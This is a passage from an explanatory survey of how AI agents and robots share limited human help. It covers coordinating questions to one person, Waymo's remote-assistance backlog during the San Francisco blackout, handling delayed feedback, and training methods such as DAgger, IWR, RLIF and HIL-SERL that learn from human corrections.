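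When C joins them, the first period costs 5.61. If the manager answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B and C will both need the manager, at a cost of 2.20, and a 10% chance that only C will, at a cost of 0.60. The total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.65. If the manager answers B first, there is a 75% chance that A's search will succeed and leave only C, at a cost of 0.60, and a 25% chance that it will fail and A and C will both need the manager, at a cost of 5.20. The total is 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = 7.36.

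So B should now go first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent can probably find its own answer, and that matters more than A's urgency while C is waiting. A score based on each task alone therefore can't always produce the right order, because it would have to rank A above B when C is absent and B above A when C is waiting.

### Putting a price on the person's attention

A computer can find the best plan for a few tasks by working through every possible situation, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only two kinds of problem exactly: each task by itself, and each pair of tasks sharing the person. It then computes

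price of a pair = cost when the two tasks share one person − cost when each has its own

estimated future cost = sum of the tasks' separate costs + sum of the prices of all pairs

In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. It handles the three purchases correctly because, once the manager has answered any question, at most two tasks remain, and the estimate is exact for two tasks.

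In the simplest case, neither agent can find its own answer and neither has other work. Sharing a manager then adds a delay cost equal to the smaller of the two tasks' delay costs per period, divided by *a*. If the manager is free half the time (*a* = 0.5) and the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, which adds 2. The total rises quickly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tasks. Ten tasks with a delay cost of 1 per period would have a total delay cost of 20 if each had its own manager. With one shared manager, their 45 pairs add 90, which brings the total to 110.

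Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and at worst 1.87% above it. Its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Most of these savings don't come from coordination, though. The full policy saved only 1.1% compared with a version that weighs searching against asking for each agent but ignores the queue. In a separate set of larger simulations, the advantage was 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Someone running three or four agents would therefore get nearly all the benefit from agents that each decide sensibly when to ask, and coordination becomes important only with dozens of agents.

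The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out sets of four purchasing tasks, with a scripted human who knew the answers. When the human was free a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, coordinated agents had 11.2% lower costs than agents that ignored the queue. A search had a 24% chance of success. By the condition above, it was worth 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25) = 1.08 to an agent with nothing else to do, which is less than 1.5, so agents that considered only themselves never searched. The coordinated agents searched 3.6 times per set because a success also freed the human for someone else. With ten sets per setting, the result varied widely, but the researchers' model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the human was always free and the search cost was high, coordination made no difference.

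The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that agents never act on a guess, whereas real ones often do, as the experiments on timing showed. It also assumes that every answer is correct and that the person's availability in one period doesn't affect the next, although people tend to sit down, clear several questions and leave. The controller needs the probabilities in advance, and when the researchers gave it an estimate of the person's availability that was too low, it did slightly worse on average than the version that ignores the queue. Each question also needs its own answer, so the model can't represent a single fact that would settle hundreds of questions at once.

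### Allocating operators across a robot fleet

The same problem arises when robots need a few minutes of an operator's help. One approach models it as a restless bandit, a problem in which someone can attend to only a few of many processes while all of them keep changing. According to the literature review in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Dahiya and colleagues applied this model to robot fleets in 2022 and worked out when a ranking known as the Whittle index is suitable.

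A robot's index is the number of points that could be deducted for each minute of the operator's time before helping that robot stopped being worthwhile. If one robot's index is 6 points a minute and another's is 2, the operator goes to the first. The software can compute each index separately, so the method works for large fleets. The drawback, as the example of the three purchases shows, is that a separate score for each task can't take account of what else is waiting. This matters less if robots can't solve their own problems, since much of the reason the order changed in that example was that A had a good chance of not needing the manager.

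Other methods do not use separate scores. One from 2022 computes a joint schedule for all the robots, but it requires advance knowledge of how long each job will take with and without help. Another, from 2024, has robots bid for an operator whose skill is uncertain, and the bids include the value of learning how good the operator is.

Fleet-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds learning and extends the takeover methods of the previous section to many robots and several people. The software ranks the robots, for example by how unfamiliar their situations are and how likely they are to fail, and assigns people to those ranked highest. All the robots share one policy, so correcting one can improve the whole fleet. In simulations with 100 robots, the researchers' preferred version achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods they compared it with. This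 measure divides the fleet's performance by the amount of human help it used. Which robot an operator should help might reasonably depend on whether a company cares more about filling today's orders or improving the policy for next month.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Robotaxi companies share human assistants on a much larger scale. Waymo's cars drive themselves and request help when they meet something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction. An assistant looks at the scene and gives advice, which the car can reject, and is then free to help any other car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. These numbers have probably changed, because Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster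 than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

One person can cover so many cars because the assistants don't watch them continuously and most exchanges last seconds. In a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, also wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant replies. This is much like the withdrawable question in the model above, since the car sends its request early, keeps working, and no longer needs the reply if it solves the problem first.

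It is hard to judge whether 70 people are enough, because nobody outside the company knows how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

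The senator's office also says that an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Hurrying assistants to shorten a queue could make such mistakes more likely.

### How a queue overflows

Assumed request rates can show how close such a system is to overload. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, and the staff are busy about a third of the time. If each car asks every 15 minutes, they send 200 a minute, which is more than the staff can handle.

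The queue then starts growing by 60 cars a minute. If every car stands still until it gets an answer, the queue levels off at about 900 cars, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each of those cars would wait more than six minutes for 30 seconds of help. The network typically adds a quarter of a second or less each way, so it would cause almost none of the delay.

A problem in one city could be enough to cause this. Suppose a local emergency affects 829 cars, while the other 2,171 still ask for help once an hour and use 36 of the 140 requests the staff can handle each minute. The staff would fall behind if each affected car asked more than once every eight minutes. A car would reach that rate if it came to a dead traffic light every two minutes and asked for confirmation at one in four. The staff could fall behind at a lower rate, since Waymo gives each request only to an assistant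 certified for that type.

Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. Such forecasts work well when cars run into trouble independently, because random variation across thousands of cars largely cancels out, but they work badly when one event triggers requests from hundreds of cars at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

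According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company reports no notable problems in the first hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed down, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park cars or bring them back.

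The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some news reports were wrong to give this as the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the backlog, but the company has not said by how much.

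The number of stops is also a poor measure of the harm, because a single car in the wrong place can do a lot of damage. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

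Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Because of the first queue, firefighters who wanted a car moved had to wait in a second one. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds.

A car can usually answer its own question because the obstruction moves or the view clears. It then withdraws its request, which normally protects the assistants from overload. This protection probably failed when traffic lights were dead, because the lights did not recover while the cars waited, and Waymo had designed the cars to wait for confirmation if they were unsure. The number of requests rose, and the share that needed a person probably rose at the same time.

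### What the critics blamed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. Waymo did so almost an hour after the surge began. It told a city hearing in March that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, which is a fair reason to finish trips already under way but not to start new ones.

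Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, suspected that Waymo had managed the queue poorly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he warned that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests can cause "spiraling delays", worse than a staff shortage would cause alone. Some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Answering the car at the front may free five behind it, while answering the fifth achieves nothing, so a car's place in the queue should depend on the others, as with the three purchases. Smith was speculating before Waymo published its account, and the company has not released the data that would show whether the order of replies made things worse. It told the city in March that it had since created a system for prioritising problems.

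Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote assistance for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, takes almost the opposite view. He argues in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* that the cars could have pulled over by themselves and that less human involvement would make them safer. The 7,000 successful crossings give his view some support, but they don't show that the cars would have crossed safely without help in the cases where they requested it, which were presumably harder.

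### Reducing the number of questions

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there can attribute dark traffic lights to the outage. The company's product director told the hearing that these cars "don't even need to reach out" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner.

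This makes sense when hundreds of cars send nearly the same question. One person who confirms that the power is out can answer all of them, whereas if the company hired enough people to answer each car separately, most of those people would be idle on ordinary days. Someone running dozens of coding agents could likewise group questions that depend on one fact, such as which time zone the company uses, and send the answer to every agent that needs it.

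The fix also removes a safety check. If the cars handle some kind of dark junction badly, an assistant will no longer catch the mistake, and the whole fleet may repeat it. A car that is unsure for another reason, such as a police officer directing traffic, should still request help.

Knowing about blackouts will also help little in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would send different requests and assistants might have no single answer to give. For those events, a company needs spare staff or fewer cars on the road. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave the city no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

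Zoox's letter to Markey describes a more general safeguard, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a surge. The company, which also runs robotaxis, monitors how busy its assistants are. If they have too much to do, it can make fewer cars available, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre. The safeguard works only if the company acts while the queue is still short, because a car that stops accepting passengers may still need help to get off the road.

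## Answers that arrive late

A person may take minutes or hours to answer a question, even with no others waiting, and a judgment may take days to reach training. A faster network shortens neither delay, because it only speeds up the signal between operator and machine, which already takes just a fraction of a second.

### Network delay

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. The table shows how far a machine moves in that time.

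| Machine | Speed | Distance in 150 ms | Distance in 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.5 m/s | 7.5 cm | 12.5 cm |
| Car creeping forward | 2 mph | 13 cm | 22 cm |
| Car in a car park | 10 mph | 0.7 m | 1.1 m |
| Car on a city street | 30 mph | 2.0 m | 3.4 m |
| Car on a motorway | 65 mph | 4.4 m | 7.3 m |

When an operator steers directly, the delay affects both the picture and the command. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres before any response can reach it, even if the operator reacts instantly. In that time the robot arm travels 25 cm, far enough to miss a sleeve.

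Delay matters much less for advice. If an assistant suggests passing a parked lorry on the left, the suggestion is usually still good half a second later, and the car does its own steering and braking. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Such checks can fail, as the school-bus incident showed.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for advice, so each company decides for itself. The table combines the office's figures with the companies' letters, and a dash means neither gives the information.

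| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | What the vehicle does without a link or an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – | Moves to a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | Comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | – | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | – | Finds a place to pull over |
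| Zoox | – | 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |

The extra tenth of a second of delay to the Philippines probably matters little for advice, because Waymo's assistants take seconds to reply anyway, though Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk. A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds, so the advice has to concern something that changes slowly, or the car has to wait for it. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they get help.

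Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive a car remotely, as a last resort. They can take over only from a standstill, after the software has checked the connection, and can't exceed 10 mph. At that speed, if the delay were 250 milliseconds each way, the car would still move 2.2 metres before an operator could respond to a pedestrian.

### What to do while waiting

If a reply may take an hour, the agent can stop, take a safe default, continue with work that it can undo, or act on its best guess after a deadline. For the agent cleaning up old branches, stopping does no harm but delays the job. A safe default, such as deleting only the local branches whose work exists elsewhere, completes the part of the job that doesn't depend on the user's answer.

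The agent could also list the remote branches and prepare the command, at the risk of wasting that work. This requires software that can accept an answer mid-task, but language models were trained on conversations in which each side takes turns. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents a framework in which a model runs several lines of work at once and receives messages as they arrive, without further training for the task.

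Acting without an answer once a deadline passes is the riskiest option, because the agent can't infer what the user wants from silence. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a scientific agent that never approves a permission request or a high-risk confirmation on the user's behalf, even in its most autonomous mode. The software also rejects a late answer if the choices have changed since the agent asked, so a "yes" to deleting three branches can't authorise deleting five. But a colleague could add work to one of the three without changing the list of choices, so the agent should recheck the branches before deleting them.

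### Planning for silence

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes what a research group at the University of Southern California learned about deadlines from its own software assistants, which it used to manage meetings in 2000. The first version sometimes waited indefinitely for a user to say whether they were coming, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group then had the assistants act on their own after five minutes without a reply. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

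Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of moves that the assistant plans before it asks. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A strategy can also include a move that extends the deadline, such as postponing the meeting. The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the eventual decision, minus the expected losses from waiting and from extending the deadline.

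Suppose an assistant asks at 2:50 whether its user will attend a 3:00 meeting. The user's answer is worth 10 points more than the assistant's guess. Waiting costs nothing until 3:00 and then 4 points a minute, because colleagues are sitting idle. Postponing the meeting to 3:15 costs 3 points. In the office, the user takes five minutes to reply on average, and on a handheld device an hour, with the same chance of a reply in every minute. (The reply times come from the paper, and the points are invented.)

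| Strategy | User in the office | User on a handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Guess immediately | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then guess at 3:00 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 7.3 | −193 |
| Ask, postpone at 3:00, guess at 3:15 | 9.5 | 0.9 |

In the office, the user has an 86% chance of replying by 3:00, so asking and then guessing is worth 8.6. Postponing is better, because the user will almost certainly reply within the extra 15 minutes. When the user is on the handheld device, a reply is unlikely even by 3:15, so postponing mostly wastes the 3 points. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations for a small meeting. Postponing was slightly better when the user was in the office and worse when they were away from the department, and waiting indefinitely was disastrous in both cases.

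The assistant can use the same numbers to decide when to stop waiting. No fixed deadline suits every question, because the right time to stop depends on how much the answer is worth. At 3:00, a user in the office will take another five minutes on average, and waiting that long would lose 20 points, so the assistant should stop waiting for an answer worth 10. If the answer were worth 50, it should keep waiting unless it can postpone.

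A long silence alone isn't a reason to give up. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and has the same chance of bringing a reply, the expected remaining wait is as long after ten minutes as it was at the start. A deadline makes sense when something changes, for example when colleagues gather and further delay does more harm, or when the silence suggests that the user has gone home.

The team had the assistants compute a strategy for each situation and reported that the assistants never repeated the earlier disasters. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months, but the study had no control group. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

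### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often the default when nobody answers, but it can be the worst option. A car that stops in a lane of a fast road may be hit from behind, although one that has already pulled over can wait for an hour. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. For Aurora's trucks, Interiano describes a requirement that an unanswered request should not affect the truck's safety. Markey's office objects that such plans assume a vehicle can get off the road without advice. That assumption is least likely to hold when the vehicle asked for help because it couldn't find a way through.

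Software can have the same problem. If an agent stops halfway through moving a shop's orders to a new database, some orders may be in the new database and others still in the old one. The agent should therefore ask before it starts, or divide the move into stages that each end at a safe stopping point. A robot should likewise put down a full cup of coffee before it waits for help.

### Which action was the feedback about?

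A late judgment can also be hard to match to the action that prompted it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. This happens even when the delay is under a second. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The software learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. If the agent acts several times a second, it has already taken other actions by the time the person presses a key.

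TAMER therefore divides the credit for each key press among recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the person was reacting to it:

credit = probability that the person's reaction time falls within the period when that action was under way

In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 200 and 600 milliseconds. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets about 25%, and the two before that get about 37.5% each.

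| Time before the key press | Part that fits the reaction time | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | None | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |

Suppose the software predicted signals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the last three actions in the table. Its combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. If the person signals +1, the error is 0.8, and the software raises its predictions for the three actions in proportion to their credit. It makes no update when the person gives no signal, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

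Nineteen people trained the simulated car, and on average their agents did better over the first few attempts than agents that learned from the task's own score. The experiment didn't test how much of this advantage came from dividing the credit. The method assumes that each key press concerns a single action, though a person may be judging a whole manoeuvre.

When a programmer reports on Thursday that Monday's change broke something, reaction times don't help, and the agent needs a record that links the report to the change. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory that gives each such link a confidence value. The value is 1 if the report includes the identifier of the earlier event, 0.75 if the software has to guess from recent events in the same session and project, and 0 if nothing fits. Every guess gets 0.75, however close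 the match, so including the identifier is much safer.

### How much delay slows learning

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how delay affects an agent that keeps choosing while it waits for feedback. The agent's regret is the reward that the best fixed choice would have earned, minus what the agent earned. How regret grows depends on *G*, the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If an agent makes one decision a day, a week's delay matters little because *G* is only about seven. Even a day's delay matters a great deal to an agent that makes a thousand decisions a day, since *G* is then about a thousand.

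If the options keep the same average quality, the delay only adds to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (how much worse the option is than the best × most answers outstanding for it)

If the rewards can change in any way, even the worst possible one, the delay multiplies the regret:

regret with delay ≤ (*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1))

Here *n* is the number of decisions and *f*(*n*) is the limit on regret without delay, which is often roughly proportional to √*n*. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, *f*(*n*) is exactly √*n*, and up to 99 answers are outstanding at any time. Without delay, the limit is 100. If the agent chooses between two options of stable quality, one worse by 0.1, the delay adds at most 9.9. If rewards change over time, the limit becomes 100 × √100 = 1,000.

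The difference arises because a late answer is as informative as a prompt one when the options are stable. When they can change, Joulani and colleagues' method runs up to *G* + 1 separate learners. Each waits for its own answer before choosing again, so it learns from only a small share of the decisions. These formulas are upper limits, and for changing rewards the researchers could confirm that the limit is tight only when the agent also learns what rewards its other options would have given.

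*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extended this work to tasks with many steps. When the agent learns the losses of all its options, regret grows roughly as √(*K* + *D*), where *K* is the number of attempts and *D* is the sum of their feedback delays. If there are 10,000 attempts and feedback on each arrives 99 attempts late, regret is again about ten times as high as without delay. People's preferences usually change more slowly than this worst case allows, so an assistant learning how someone likes their shirts folded can probably wait a week for its training data.

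### Feedback on an old policy

Training may change a policy before feedback on it arrives. Suppose operators spent January correcting a laundry robot that kept snagging sleeves, and by March it uses a different grip. The corrections still show how to free a sleeve, but the robot now rarely snags one, and nobody has yet corrected the mistakes that the new grip causes.

Praise and criticism can go out of date in a worse way, because people judge an action against what they have come to expect. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes COACH, a 2017 method by MacGlashan and colleagues that treats feedback as an advantage rather than a reward for this reason. Suppose a robot usually takes 100 seconds to fold a item and gets a thumbs-up for doing it in 80. Once it usually takes 60 seconds, training on that thumbs-up would teach it to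 slow down. A comparison between two folds keeps its meaning for longer, because it doesn't depend on what was usual at the time. Developers should at least store the policy version with every rating.

Training can also continue without waiting for every judgment. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) addresses language-model training in which some scores, including those from human reviewers, arrive several updates late. The method keeps a queue of missing scores and, when one arrives, adds a limited correction to the advantage in the next update. Raj proves that the corrections introduce no overall bias if training eventually uses each late score in full and the adjustment for policy changes is itself unbiased. In a small artificial problem, the method reduced the policy's bias by a factor of up to 47.9. It also did better than waiting for the slow scores and took less time. It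 has not yet shown the same benefit with real reviewers.

Training without the missing answers under-represents recent comparisons, because many of their answers haven't arrived yet. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to answers that were less likely to have arrived by now. For example, if each of yesterday's comparisons had a 25% chance of being answered by now, each answer received counts four times. The method outperformed the alternatives in simulations and in tests on choosing prompts for language models. It needs a good estimate of how quickly people reply, and a single hasty answer can have a large effect when it counts several times.

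## Training on corrections and takeovers

The developer has to decide what the policy should learn from a correction. Most early methods trained the policy to copy whatever the person did, assuming the person had acted well. Several newer methods treat a correction as evidence that may be partly wrong.

### Why small errors multiply

Small errors can compound when a robot only copies demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much this can matter and introduces DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to fix it.

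Suppose a task has *T* = 100 steps, and in situations from the demonstrations the policy differs from the expert with probability *ε* = 0.001 per step. About one run in ten then contains a mistake. If the policy never recovers, the mistake ruins every later step, which is about 50 steps on average, so the average loss is about 5 steps per run. A task twice as long has twice as many chances for a mistake, and each mistake ruins twice as many steps, so the loss grows with *T*². The formal limit is somewhat looser:

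cost of plain copying ≤ expert's cost + *T*²*ε*

With these numbers the extra cost is at most 10. This bound grows with *T*², and the actual extra cost can too. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from earlier work, the same numbers give about 4.7 mistakes per run.

Now suppose the expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, and the policy's error rate is 0.001 there. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

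cost after training on the learner's own situations ≤ expert's cost + *uTε*

If *u* is 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier limit.

Both limits assume that the penalty for each step is between 0 and 1. The improvement also depends on how quickly the expert can recover. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, as spilled coffee does, *u* can be as high as 100, and the limit is 10 again. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the two error rates refer to different situations. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time on demonstrations may do worse in the situations its own mistakes create.

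### The DAgger loop

DAgger collects those messes and has the expert label them:

```
D ← empty dataset
policy 1 ← any starting policy
for i = 1 to N:
    run the task, using the expert's action with probability β(i)
        and policy i's action otherwise
    for every situation visited:
        add (situation, what the expert would do) to D
    policy i+1 ← train a policy to copy all of D
return the policy that does best on validation data
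```

The expert usually has full control in the first round (*β* = 1). Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after that often works best. Each round adds to the old data, so the new policy trains on the situations that all the earlier policies got into.

They prove that after roughly *uT* rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uTε* plus a constant, where *ε* is the error of the best single policy on all the situations visited during training. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training problem, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet. The theorem therefore explains why the method should help modern robots but doesn't guarantee that it will.

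### What occasional takeovers leave out

Labelling every situation is rarely practical for a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second has 600 situations to label. For each one, the person has to guess how the robot arm should move without feeling the effect of the movement. It's much easier to watch and take over when something goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.

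But takeovers produce much patchier data. If the person steers for 60 of those 600 steps, the other 540 have no expert label. HG-DAgger discards them and trains on the 60, which all come from moments of trouble. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that a policy retrained without examples of its own behaviour can change greatly and start making new mistakes elsewhere. Keeping all 600 steps avoids this, but then only a tenth of the new data shows how to get out of trouble.

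Their remedy, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps everything and draws half of each training batch from the human steps and half from the robot's. The weight on each human step is

*α* = number of robot steps / number of human steps

In this example *α* is 9, so each human step counts as much as nine robot steps. Human steps get more weight because people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as getting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works. The timing of a takeover shows where the bottleneck is, and the person's movements show how to get through it.

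The team tested this on two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring with one operator and a coffee machine task with three. They started with 30 demonstrations from each operator and added three rounds of takeovers.

| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers, HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
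| Takeovers, all steps weighted equally | 74.7% | – |
| Takeovers, IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The advantage comes mostly from the weighting rather than from better data. IWR still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee when applied to the data collected with HG-DAgger. Each figure is an average over only a few training runs, and it uses the best saved version from each run, which inflates every method's results.

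One weakness of IWR is that it also copies what the robot did just before the takeover, even though the person stepped in because something was going wrong.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the only source of reward. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that avoids takeovers. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, an action ten steps earlier that always leads to the takeover has a value of about −0.35. The policy can therefore also learn to avoid the earlier actions that lead to the mistake.

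For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learned to avoid takeovers would slow down earlier. The method assumes that people are good at noticing when the robot is doing badly, even if their own corrections are poor.

To test this, the researchers built simulated experts of varying skill. A separate model usually triggered a takeover when it rated the expert's action as clearly better than the robot's. In a second version, takeovers happened at random. The table shows scores for a robot hand turning a pen and a one-legged hopping robot. A score of 100 matches a good reference expert.

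| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, judged takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 73.5 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen | about 40 | 60.0 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| Pen | about 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 80.3 | 109.2 | 93.8 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 40.7 | 108.4 | 103.9 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

With judged takeovers, the robot could become far better than the expert who corrected it. The pen results fit the explanation well, since random timing removed most of the benefit. The hopper results are harder to explain. The timing of random takeovers shouldn't provide any information about the robot's mistakes, yet the robot still scored 75 or more, so it must have learned a good deal from something else.

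The theory makes the same assumption explicit. Suppose the best possible policy scores 100, the expert's own policy scores 40, and the policy implied by the expert's judgement scores 90. Leaving aside an error term that both limits share, the theory limits RLIF's shortfall from the best policy to 10 and DAgger's to 60. If the expert judges no better than they act, the two limits are equal. Worse judgement also led to worse policies in the simulations.

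With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 100% of tests after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95%. The operators were presumably paying attention, but if an operator looks away for a minute, the robot's mistakes in that minute get a reward of 0, the same as good work.

### Storing corrections as experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which rewards the robot for finishing the task and treats corrections as useful experience for learning to finish it. Before training the robot, the team trains a classifier that recognises success from camera images and gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

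The system keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in one store and data from the robot's practice in another. An operator can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in every direction. According to *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes this kind of training, the system adds every step to the practice store and also copies the human steps into the demonstration store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so corrections get extra weight, much as in IWR.

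The difference is in what the robot does with them. It learns a function *Q* that estimates how much reward will follow an action, using

target for *Q* = reward now + discount × *Q* of the policy's next action

and then shifts its policy towards actions with a higher *Q*. A clumsy correction that leads to success raises the estimates for the actions in it, but the robot is free to prefer a quicker way if it finds one.

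After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Compared with imitation learning on the same amount of human data, the success rate was on average 101% higher in relative terms, and the robots were 1.8 times as fast. The imitation policies didn't learn from the robot's own practice, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of corrections.

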